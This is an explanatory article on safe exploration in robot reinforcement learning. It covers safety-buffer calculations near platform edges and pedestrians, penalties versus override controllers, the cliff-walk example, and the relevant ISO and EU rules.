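# Safety buffers, penalties and overriding controllers in robot reinforcement learning near people and edges

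## What is safe exploration for a robot, and why do people and edges differ?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error when some errors would do serious harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward over time, without being told which actions are correct. A program playing a video game loses only a few points on a bad try, but a heavy robot working next to people or a drop can injure somebody or wreck itself.

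### A robot on a platform

A robot might carry parcels along a railway platform while passengers walk about. It reads its sensors and chooses a command for its wheels ten times a second. The *state* is the robot's position, speed and heading, and the positions of the people around it. The *action* is the wheel command. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to what happens next, such as +100 for a delivered parcel and −0.01 for every decision along the way, to discourage delay. The *policy* is the rule, learned from experience, by which the robot chooses an action in each state. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), uses these terms.

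The robot's aim is a large *return*, which means the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a delivery ten seconds away counts for $0.99^{100}$, or about 37% of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for less than 0.003%, and the robot has practically no reason to set off. Disasters shrink at the same rate. A fall ten seconds ahead weighs as little in the sum as a delivery ten seconds ahead.

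At the start, the robot does not know which actions earn reward. If it always repeated the best action it had found so far, it would settle on the first route that worked, perhaps a long detour round a kiosk, and never find the short one. So it has to take some actions that look worse than the best known one, which is called *exploration*. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best known action the rest of the time. With ε at 5%, the parcel robot makes a random move every two seconds on average, even when it is rolling along the edge with a passenger beside it. García and Fernández call most exploration methods blind to risk, and warn that a helicopter learning to hover with ε-greedy may crash constantly.

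More sophisticated exploration methods can be more dangerous than random moves. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes the R-MAX algorithm, which adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every move whose result is still poorly known. On the platform, the robot knows least about the space beyond the edge, so a move in that direction would carry the full bonus. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) suggests that strategies that follow one exploratory plan over a long time could do more harm than random moves. That seems right for this robot, because random moves left and right partly cancel out, while a plan to explore the space beyond the edge would keep moving the robot toward it.

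A robot that starts with no knowledge can learn where the danger is only by going there. García and Fernández point out that random exploration has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) similarly write that a robot using model-free learning, which builds no predictive model of its surroundings, cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Learning from similar actions helps a little, since a robot that has fallen off the north end of a platform may then keep away from the south end. But the first fall still has to happen unless knowledge comes from outside, as a map, a rule, a human supervisor or a controller that engineers already trust.

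### Where the term comes from

The phrase "safe exploration" goes back at least to 2008, when Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues set out to define the problem in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They were concerned with industrial equipment such as gas turbines, which are expensive and in use, so a learning controller can't experiment on them as freely as it can in simulation. They proposed a *safety function*, which estimates how dangerous an action is before the machine carries it out, and a *backup policy*, which leads the machine back to a safe state when it leaves one.

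Seven years later, García and Fernández's survey gathered the scattered work on risk and divided it into methods that change what the robot tries to maximise and methods that change how it explores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then included safe exploration in its short list of research problems in AI safety, and called it arguably the most studied of them. The term is still in use, as in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026).

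### Doomed before anything has gone wrong

A *failure state* is a state that must never occur. For the parcel robot, the failure states are having a wheel over the edge and touching a person with more than the allowed force. Checking at every step that the robot doesn't enter a failure state isn't enough to keep it safe, because momentum can carry it into one even after it starts braking.

Suppose a robot is moving towards the edge at 1 m/s. It is 0.1 m away, has no room to swerve, and needs 0.15 m to stop. All its wheels are on the platform, no sensor reports a fault, and it has not broken the rule, but it will fall whatever it does. If the brakes slow it at a constant rate, it goes over about an eighth of a second later, still moving at nearly 0.6 m/s. At half the speed in the same spot, it could stop in less than 4 cm. A map of the platform with a fixed danger strip is therefore not enough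 to determine whether a state is safe, because the width of the strip depends on speed.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give the definition that this calls for. Write $\mathcal{X}_F$ for the set of failure states and $\phi_x^u(t)$ for where the robot is at time $t$ if it starts in state $x$ and follows controller $u$. Then

$$\mathcal{X}_V = \{x : \text{there is a } u \text{ such that } \phi_x^u(t) \notin \mathcal{X}_F \text{ for all } t\}$$

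is the *viability kernel*, the collection of all states from which some course of action avoids failure for ever. A *safe set* is any collection of states within which the robot can keep itself for ever in this way, and the viability kernel is the largest one. Note how little the definition promises. It requires that a way out exists, and leaves open whether the robot's policy takes it. Outside the kernel no way out exists at all, and failure follows within finite time.

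Motion-planning researchers arrived at the same idea in a different way. *Inevitable collision states* gives that name to states from which the robot will hit a fixed or moving obstacle whatever path it takes. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) describes a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall, and shows that the region grows with the square of the speed. In his example of a point moving on a line, a simple calculation gives the region's exact boundary. For realistic robots in clutter, he writes, there is no practical way to compute the region accurately. Most methods built on safe sets therefore approximate the safe set, and have to make it too small rather than too large.

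Hans and colleagues also noticed this problem, and they distinguish the doomed states from the ones just before them. They call a state *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee escape from it, and *critical* if escape is still possible but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. At 1 m/s and 0.2 m from the edge, the parcel robot is in a critical state. It will stop with 5 cm to spare if it brakes now, but if it rolls on for one more decision (0.1 s), it will be in the doomed state described above.

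A learner that judges a state by its immediate reward can mistake a dangerous state for an excellent one. In the simulated turbine that Hans and colleagues tested, more fuel gives more power and more reward, but it also increases a humming in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. By their equations, a turbine with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 1 earns a reward of about 3.2, while the best safe policy averages about 1.17. But that state is already supercritical. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming keeps growing, and on the sixth step the reward drops below −1, the threshold for damage.

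Moldovan and Abbeel object to treating safety as a property of states. In a small example, they show that a safe policy and an unsafe one can use the same action in the same state and differ only in how often they make risky moves. This matters when outcomes depend on chance, which Massiani and colleagues leave out for clarity. If a wet strip beside the edge gives the robot a 0.1% chance of skidding off on each trip, one trip looks acceptable, but over a thousand trips the chance of a fall is about 63%. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety for whole policies. If someone recalls the robot at a random moment, it must be able to get home with at least a chosen probability. This definition is more accurate when the robot can slip, but it is hard to work with. They prove that deciding whether such a policy exists is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case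 in reasonable time, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check.

### The edge and the passenger

The platform edge is in most respects an easier hazard than a person because it doesn't move. Engineers can measure and map it once, and the robot's own position and speed are then nearly all the information needed to avoid it. In Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), Puze Liu and colleagues describe a method that uses known constraints, such as fixed obstacles and joint limits, to restrict the robot to actions that respect them. In simulated air hockey, their robot arms learned the game while keeping violations small, but never exactly zero, because a digital controller acts in steps and drifts slightly between them.

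An edge is dangerous because a fall cannot be undone. Most theory of exploration assumes *ergodicity*, which means that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel describe this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Under that assumption, a robot can make mistakes freely as it explores, since it can always return and do better. A crashed helicopter cannot return, and neither can a parcel robot lying on the rails. Moldovan and Abbeel expect most physical systems to break before they have explored a reasonable amount.

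Passengers, unlike edges, move and respond to the robot. As they move, the set of safe states changes. Gu and colleagues describe a robot in a public space that plans its path round pedestrians and signals to them to step aside, while the pedestrians plan their paths round the robot and signal back. Passengers who have watched the robot brake for them all week may well start cutting in front of it, and the robot's experience from Monday would then no longer match how they behave on Friday.

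Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee weakens here. Their method can satisfy a constraint at each step, but things outside the robot's control may still trap it over many steps, as a group of predators can corner prey that dodges each one correctly. A crowd leaving a train can also box a robot in without anyone meaning to.

A robot may also be unable to see some of the people near it. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* acknowledges that a robot with a limited view among unknown moving obstacles cannot, in general, guarantee that it will never be in a collision, since someone may step out from behind a pillar and walk into it. The paper instead uses a weaker guarantee, *passive motion safety*, which means that the robot will be at rest if a collision does happen. Standing still fully protects a robot from an edge,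 but a person can still walk into a stationary robot.

The last difference is in what a robot can learn from experience. A laboratory can let its robot fall off a low step onto foam and accept some broken wheels, but it can't let the robot hit people to collect the collision data it would need. What the robot knows about hitting people has to come from near misses, dummies, simulated pedestrians, or rules that engineers write in advance.

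### Two tools, and two kinds of safety

Engineers mostly use one of two tools. A *penalty* is a negative reward for reaching a failure state or coming too close to one. When the robot goes too near the edge, the penalty lowers its return, and the policy shifts through learning. An *override*, also called a safety filter or shield, is a separate controller that checks each of the policy's *proposed actions* against its information about the hazard and replaces dangerous ones. The *executed action* is either the proposed action or its replacement, possibly a *fallback* such as braking to a stop.

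*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a helicopter with a hard-coded override that takes over from the learned policy when the helicopter gets too close to the ground, and spins up the propellers to gain height. According to the paper, this approach is good enough when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but is unlikely to be enough for a power grid or a search-and-rescue mission. A platform edge fits the simpler case well, but a platform full of people fits it less well.

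An override also has to act in time. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), by García and Fernández, the robot explores by adding small amounts of noise to a baseline controller's actions, and hands control back to that controller when it reaches an unfamiliar state. Their later survey criticised this on-off switch because, by the time the robot is far enough from known states to trigger it, following the teacher's advice "may be too late". The robot may already be in a doomed state by then.

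Any claim that a method is safe needs to specify whether it covers learning, deployment or both. García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning covers safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which are two separate guarantees. Fraunhofer's *Machine Learning*, an online overview by the German research organisation, notes that methods which build safety into the policy's objective often assume that the robot will enter unsafe states before it has learned a safe policy. Massiani and colleagues say that their results concern the best controller for the problem, not safety during learning.

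Suppose one parcel robot trains with penalties in a padded hall and falls four hundred times before it stops falling, while another trains on the real platform under an override and never falls. The second robot has the better record at the end of training, but that record reflects the policy and the override together. Its policy may have learned to keep clear of the edge, or it may still output commands that would drive the robot off the platform twice an hour, because it has never experienced the consequences. The count of falls is zero in both cases, but if the override fails or someone removes it, the robot with the second kind of policy will drive off the edge.

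### Why simulation does not settle it

Robot builders routinely train robots in simulation first. This helps a great deal, because a simulated robot can go over an edge a million times without damage, and the policy has already been trained out of its crude mistakes before it runs on the real platform. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommends doing as much exploration as possible in simulation, but expects that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot capture many complex situations perfectly. Gu and colleagues call discrepancies between simulated and real models inevitable.

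Near an edge, a small difference between the simulator and the real world can make a robot fall. If the simulated brakes stop the robot in 0.12 m but the real ones need 0.15 m on damp tiles, a policy that has learned to brake 0.13 m from the edge will never fall in simulation but will fall on the real tiles. The gap is wider with people, because simulated passengers walk the way a programmer assumed they would, and more training against them can't reveal what the programmer left out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests a compromise in which the robot learns about danger in the simulator and then explores more conservatively in the real world, which for the robot on damp tiles would mean braking at least 2 cm sooner.

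## How wide must the safety buffer be?

A *safety buffer* is the distance a robot keeps from a person or an edge so that it can stop or turn in time. Basic mechanics is enough to calculate the width for an edge. The calculation for a person has more terms, mainly because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes.

### The edge

Suppose the parcel robot drives straight at the platform edge at speed $v$. A reaction time $T_r$ passes before the brakes bite, and the robot covers $vT_r$ at full speed. It then slows at a constant rate $a$. That takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so braking adds $v^2/2a$. The robot may also be nearer to the edge than its sensors and map indicate, by up to an error $Z$. The buffer has to cover all of this:

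$$d_{\text{edge}} = vT_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + Z$$

A robot moving at 1 m/s takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop, decelerating at about 3.3 m/s². It rolls 0.10 m before the brakes act and 0.15 m while they do. Adding 0.05 m for position error gives a buffer of 0.30 m.

Only the 0.15 m braking distance is a hard limit, since a robot closer than that at 1 m/s has left the viability kernel. The other 0.15 m allows for slow electronics and an imperfect map, so better engineering can reduce it.

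A robot that approaches an edge at a shallow angle can have a narrower buffer, since only the part of its speed directed towards the edge affects how much room it needs. An exploring robot should not rely on this narrower buffer, because its next random action may turn it towards the drop.

### A person who keeps walking

For people, engineers use a rule called *speed and separation monitoring*. A control system tracks the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and it slows or stops the robot before that distance falls below a limit, the *protective separation distance*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the rule in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives its formula:

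$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

For the parcel robot at 1 m/s, the terms work out as follows, with the edge alongside for comparison.

| Term | What it covers | Edge (m) | Walking person (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | the person's walk while the robot reacts and brakes | none | 0.64 |
| $S_r$ | the robot's travel before the brakes act | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $S_s$ | the robot's travel while it brakes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
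| $C$ | how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | none | 0.10 |
| $Z_d$ | error in the person's position | none | 0.05 |
| $Z_r$ | error in the robot's position | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.30 | 1.09 |

The 0.64 m is how far a person walks, at the standard speed of 1.6 m/s, in the 0.4 s that the robot needs to react and stop. That is well over half of the total. Better brakes shrink the buffer for people more than the buffer for edges, because they shorten both the robot's travel and the time in which the person can walk. If the parcel robot braked twice as hard, the edge buffer would shrink by less than 8 cm and the buffer for people by more than 31 cm.

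Robot arms on fixed bases need similar distances. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes an arm that takes 0.1 s to react and 0.43 s to stop, so the buffer needs 0.85 m just to cover how far a person walks in that time. For a small UR3 arm moving at 0.5 m/s, *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a total of about 0.8 m.

The reach allowance $C$ is the least certain number in the table, and 0.10 m is probably too small. *3D detection zone* (2026), a guidance paper from the German accident insurers (DGUV), applies the current rules to a camera system that watches the space around a robot. A system that reliably detects objects 55 mm across can detect an arm from the elbow upwards, so the allowance has to cover only the forearm and hand, 388 mm. At 70 mm the system may miss the arm altogether, and the allowance rises to 850 mm. With a 0.3 s response,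 the full distances are 973 mm and 1,450 mm. If the same allowances hold for the parcel robot, its buffer grows from 1.09 m to about 1.43 m with the finer sensor and 1.91 m with the coarser one, so the choice between these sensors affects the buffer more than halving the robot's speed would.

ISO has since moved the rule into ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition named speed and separation monitoring but gave no details. The 2025 edition puts the rule in clause 5.14.5 of Part 2 and the distance formulas, taken from ISO/TS 15066, in Annex L. ISO's published table of contents (2025) marks this annex as normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it.

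### What speed and delay cost

The next table repeats both sums for other speeds and reaction times, with the same brakes and the same allowances.

| Robot's speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Edge (m) | Walking person (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.13 |

Doubling a robot's speed from 1 to 2 m/s quadruples its braking distance and nearly triples the buffer it needs at an edge. Near a person, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 cm to the buffer, because the person and the robot both keep moving during the delay. An extra 0.4 s therefore widens that buffer as much as doubling the speed does.

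Very fast hardware can greatly reduce the distance, but published examples need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) considers an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 ms and stops in 100 ms. It calculates a distance of 0.236 m, before any allowance for reach or for error in the person's position. That total includes only 5 cm for braking. An arm that slows steadily from 5 m/s to a stop in 100 ms travels 25 cm, which would make the total 0.436 m.

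Engineers can also run the formula backwards. Instead of fixing the speed and asking for the distance, the control system measures the distance $S$ and works out the highest speed it may allow. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the result, with one allowance $C$ for all the uncertainty in perception:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 - 2a(C - S)} - aT_r - v_h$$

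Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot. With a passenger 1.09 m away, the parcel robot may travel at 1 m/s. At 0.8 m it may travel at 0.65 m/s, and at 0.36 m it must stand still. The buffer therefore shrinks as the robot slows. Such distances also appear in ISO 13855, the general standard on where to place safety sensors. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, says on its page *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* that the 2024 edition adds calculations for distances that change as the machine runs.

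A robot can work even closer to people if it tracks them precisely. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that some arms can keep working with a person about 0.2 m away if the system continuously measures the person's pose and computes everywhere the person could reach in time. The parcel robot could not work this close, because its slow reaction and sensor errors use up 0.36 m before it moves.

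### Close work, where contact may happen

A person cannot hand a part to a robot that stops whenever they come within arm's length. For such work, the standards allow *power and force limiting*, under which the robot may touch a person while moving, as long as the contact stays below set limits. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the rule as a cap on the energy transferred to the person, which engineers convert into a speed limit for the robot.

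In the usual model, the body region acts as a spring of stiffness $k$. By the time the force reaches its limit $F_{\max}$, the spring has absorbed $F_{\max}^2/2k$ of energy. A robot of effective mass $m_r$ that meets a body region of effective mass $m_h$ at speed $v$ brings $\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2$ to the collision, where $\mu = m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h)$. Setting the two energies equal gives

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

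If the force limit is 150 N, the stiffness is 25,000 N/m, and the robot and the person each have an effective mass of 40 kg, the robot may move at about 0.21 m/s. A light arm with an effective mass of 4 kg could move at 0.5 m/s. The inputs are round figures chosen for illustration and do not come from the standard.

Hartmann and colleagues explain that the limits in the 2025 edition depend on whether contact is *transient* or *quasi-static*. In transient contact, the struck body part can recoil, as when the parcel robot bumps a passenger in the open. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps the body part against something, such as a kiosk. Annex M lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. The annex is informative, not binding, but the main text refers to it and requires the company that installs the robot to measure the forces and pressures. Hartmann and colleagues expect that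 separation monitoring will often work better for faster applications.

Combining the two rules, as *Safe physical HRI* sets out to do, shortens the buffer only a little. If the parcel robot only had to slow to 0.21 m/s by the time of contact, its buffer at 1 m/s would fall from 1.09 m to 0.98 m. The main benefit is at close range, where the robot could keep moving slowly past the point where the separation rule would stop it.

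This is weak protection on a railway platform. The cap applies to the robot's speed, and a passenger who walks into the robot at 1.6 m/s adds far more speed to the collision than the robot does. The limits are also based on pain thresholds. A painless push could still make someone lose their balance next to a two-metre drop, so the force limit would need to be stricter near the edge.

### What breaks the sums

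The 1.09 m buffer assumes that the robot can see the person at that distance. If a pillar hides everything beyond 0.6 m, a passenger can step out at 0.6 m, so the robot should pass the pillar at no more than 0.38 m/s. The calculation must use the distance to the nearest place where a person could be, because a robot that uses the distance to the nearest *visible* person will pass at full speed.

People can also move faster than 1.6 m/s. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling, according to its catalogue entry (ISO, 2010), and all three happen on platforms. The parcel robot would need a buffer of 2.45 m for a passenger running for a train at 5 m/s. If the robot starts to react when the runner is 1.09 m away, the runner reaches it less than 0.2 s later, while the robot is still moving at about 0.7 m/s. Arms also move faster than walking bodies, and ISO 13855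 uses 2 m/s for them.

A slow sensor lengthens the reaction time, often without anyone recording the delay. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) counts data collection and processing on remote computers as part of the time needed to detect a worker. If a sensor delivers two frames a second, a person may start walking just after one frame and go unnoticed until the next. A half-second delay adds 1.3 m to the parcel robot's buffer. Waiting for the policy's next decision can also lengthen the reaction time. The parcel robot decides ten times a second, so if nothing checks distances between decisions, this wait alone can account for the whole 0.1 s in the sum. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, separate the safety check from the policy's decisions.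 In their example, the policy acts five times a second, while the safety check runs 250 times a second.

If a wet platform halves the robot's grip, braking takes 0.30 m instead of 0.15 m and 0.6 s instead of 0.3 s, so the edge buffer rises to 0.45 m and the buffer around a person to 1.72 m. The current rules that DGUV describes include an extra allowance for moving machinery whose brakes weaken. Wet tiles also lengthen the stopping distance, so engineers should measure it on the worst floor they expect rather than on a clean test track.

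A cliff sensor is a small downward-facing sensor that detects where the floor ends. It protects a robot only if it detects the edge far enough ahead for the robot to stop. If it measures the floor 0.10 m in front of the wheels, with the same 0.05 m error, the parcel robot must travel no faster than 0.33 m/s. At 1 m/s, the robot would fall even if it detected the edge and braked correctly. A robot that can reverse or move sideways needs the same coverage in those directions.

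Avoiding one hazard can also bring the robot closer to the other. A robot that swerves to avoid a passenger may use up its buffer to the edge, so braking is usually better near a drop.

A buffer can also be too wide. A robot that needs two clear metres will hardly move on a busy platform, and people may stop respecting its zone. In studies of workers near machines, DGUV found that cautious workers kept extra distance, while others took shortcuts and accepted entering the detection zone if this did not slow the work much. DGUV recommends fitting the zone closely to the hazard, so that people have less reason to bypass it.

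### When stopping is the danger

Every calculation so far ends with the robot standing still and assumes that a stationary robot is harmless. That assumption can fail even for wheeled robots, since one that stops on someone's foot keeps pressing on it.

A two-legged robot is hard to stop safely. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) point out that classical machine safety relies on cutting the power. An arm or a cart then brakes or coasts to rest, but a walking humanoid falls over and can hurt someone. Its safe state is a balanced stand, which lasts only while its motors, sensors and balance controller keep working. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the *fail-passive gap*.

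They found the gap by building a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid that picks up and puts down a small cube. The cell measures 3 m by 1.5 m, and a light curtain guards its open side. When a person or the robot breaks the beam, a safety controller sends a wireless stop command, and the robot should come to a balanced stand. Engineers can rate everything up to that command by established methods. For a comparable Siemens system, the published failure rates of the detection and decision stages add up to about one dangerous failure in 170 million hours. No such figure exists for the humanoid's response to the command. Its onboard computer is not safety-rated hardware, and the command may arrive mid-step, when the robot has one foot in the air. Ding and colleagues mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and steps in before that becomes impossible, but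 the monitor only gives a probability and can't guarantee a safe stop.

Such a robot therefore has no certified stopping time or stopping distance to use in the buffer formula. An engineer can measure typical values, but the worst case is a fall, in which the robot's upper body may travel a distance close to the robot's height.

Standards bodies are working on this. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found in a report on humanoids that most existing robot standards assume fixed or statically stable machines. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explained that the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the service-robot standard does not cover industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict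 the public. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and that publication was planned for about May 2028. By June 2026 the project had reached the committee-draft stage.

### Which rules cover the robot on the platform

The ISO 10218 series also applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and Hartmann and colleagues note that Part 2 now leaves out robots on driverless trucks and mobile platforms. An ISO working draft for industrial mobile robots has the same restriction to workplaces. The nearest standard for a robot among passengers is ISO 13482 on service robots, whose second edition was a final draft awaiting ISO approval in June 2026. An engineer who keeps the parcel robot 1.09 m from passengers is applying a factory rule that assumes trained adults at work. Passengers include children and people running for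 trains, which is a reason to treat 1.09 m as a minimum.

None of these standards is a law, but from 20 January 2027 new machines sold in the EU will have to meet the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). Until then the older Machinery Directive applies. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the regulation, an outside body must assess six categories of higher-risk product, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions.

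Freezing the policy before sale stops the robot learning in use but may not take it out of this category. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that behaviour learned during training can also count as self-evolving. Intertek sells assessments and cannot settle the question, but its reading fits the hazard, because a frozen policy can contain the same mistake as one that is still learning.

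Under this wording, whether a learned policy falls into the category depends on whether it ensures the safety function. If the parcel robot's policy only chooses routes, while a conventional controller enforces the 0.30 m and 1.09 m distances, the policy is arguably outside the category. If the policy itself keeps the robot off the edge, it is probably inside. This gives manufacturers a legal reason to enforce the buffer through an override rather than through the policy.

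## What does a large negative reward teach the robot?

The size of the penalty for falling only partly determines whether a robot learns to keep its distance from the edge or drive right beside it. The usual illustration is a small grid problem from Sutton and Barto's textbook.

### The cliff walk

A robot has to cross a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to a goal in the bottom right. *Temporal Difference Learning*, an online tutorial, places a cliff in the ten cells between these corners. The robot can move up, down, left or right. Every move earns a reward of −1, except that a move into the cliff earns −100 and puts the robot back at the start. The shortest route, up one row, along the cliff edge and down to the goal, takes 13 moves. The route along the top row takes 17.

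During training, the robot makes a random move 10% of the time. A quarter of those moves go down, so the chance of a fall is 2.5% for each step beside the edge and about 22% over ten cells. At 100 points per fall, the robot loses an average of about 22 points per trip along the edge, while taking the top row adds only four moves. A robot that keeps making random moves should therefore take the detour.

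Of the two learning algorithms that Sutton and Barto compare, Sarsa learns the detour and Q-learning learns the path along the edge. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and both correct it after every move. Q-learning uses the rule

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \beta\left[R + \gamma \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $S'$ is the new state, $\beta$ sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 in this problem. The maximum means that Q-learning rates the new state as if the robot will always act perfectly from then on. Sarsa replaces the maximum with $Q(S',A')$, where $A'$ is the action that the robot really takes next, including the random ones.

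In a cell beside the edge, seven moves from the goal, the best action is worth −7. Stepping down is worth −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for the walk from the start. Q-learning uses only the −7, while Sarsa also uses the −113 about once in every forty visits, which lowers its average for the cell by about 2.65 points. Over ten such cells, these reductions make Sarsa's value for the edge far lower than for the top row.

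Sutton and Barto found that Q-learning learned the better path for a robot that makes no random moves, but earned less reward than Sarsa during training because its robot occasionally fell. They add that if the random moves gradually fade to zero, both algorithms end up choosing the path along the edge.

Raising the penalty from 100 to a million would not change Q-learning's final path, because that path never enters the cliff. Sarsa's robot keeps its distance because its random moves sometimes make it fall, and each fall brings a large penalty. If the designers switch off the random moves after training, the Q-learning robot will never fall off the cliff, but it will have no buffer. On the railway platform, the parcel robot needs a 0.30 m buffer at 1 m/s, and having none would send it over the edge on the first damp tile.

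### How large the penalty has to be

If the penalty is too small, the best policy may be to fall. The parcel robot loses 0.01 points at every decision. If it cannot reach any delivery point and stands still for ever, its discounted losses add up to 1 point with $\gamma = 0.99$. A fall ends these losses, so if the penalty for falling is 0.5 points, the robot does best by driving off the platform.

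In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always removes this incentive. They subtract a penalty $p$ from the reward when the robot reaches a failure state. Above some finite threshold $p^*$, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel. It also earns as much as any safe policy could. For a robot that acts in steps, this threshold is enough:

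$$p^* = \left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}$$

Here $R_U$ is the highest reward per step in a doomed state (one outside the kernel), and $T$ is the most steps a doomed robot can delay failure. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for any action that leads outside the kernel, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for any action that leads into it or keeps the robot there. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any safe state.

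The formula compares the best case outside the kernel with the worst case inside it. A robot that leaves the kernel receives at most $R_U$ per step for $T+1$ steps, and then the penalty, which discounting has shrunk to $\gamma^T p$. A robot that stays inside can always get at least $V_{\min}$. If the worst case inside is still better than the best case outside, no optimal policy ever leaves the kernel.

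Suppose a robot can receive a reward of up to 1 on each step in a doomed state and on the step that enters one. It receives 0 everywhere else, and the lowest safe value is 0. The threshold then depends on the discount factor and the time to failure.

| Discount factor | Longest time to failure (steps) | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 2,147 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 68 |

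With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its full value, so it has to be nearly 200 times larger to have the same effect as an immediate one. With a factor of 0.99, it still counts for about 61%. The platform edge is an easy case because the penalty comes soon. At 1 m/s, a parcel robot that can no longer stop goes over within 0.3 s, or three decisions, and with the rewards in the table a penalty of about 5 would be enough.

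If one doomed state leads to another, the designer should therefore penalise the earlier one, a rule Massiani and colleagues link to the engineering motto "fail fast". They give the example of a robot that earns −1 per unit of time on a shelf and +1 while it falls, and breaks when it hits the floor. If the penalty comes only when it hits the floor, the penalty needed to keep it on the shelf grows exponentially with the length of the fall. For the parcel robot, the penalty should come when a wheel crosses the edge, not when the robot lands on the track.

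A carelessly designed task reward can also make a large penalty necessary. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When it earned 1 point only for resting at the target position, any penalty above zero kept it safe. When it instead earned 1 point for being near the right height at any speed, it could collect reward while moving too fast to recover, and the penalty had to rise to 111. With a reward function that punished high speed and thrust, the penalty had to reach 136. On the platform, a designer who rewards the robot for being near a kiosk at the edge, at any speed, makes the same mistake.

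If the penalty is above the threshold, the robot's value estimates are often all above some number inside the kernel and all below it outside, so an engineer can use them to find the kernel's boundary. Massiani and colleagues recovered the satellite's kernel this way, from values they had computed by brute force on a grid of 401 by 301 states. A robot that learned such values could use them to identify the doomed states.

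### Why the threshold is hard to use

The theorem covers only the optimal policy, so it puts no limit on falls during training. The threshold is sufficient, but a smaller penalty may also work. In practice, an engineer rarely knows what the formula requires, including the viability kernel.

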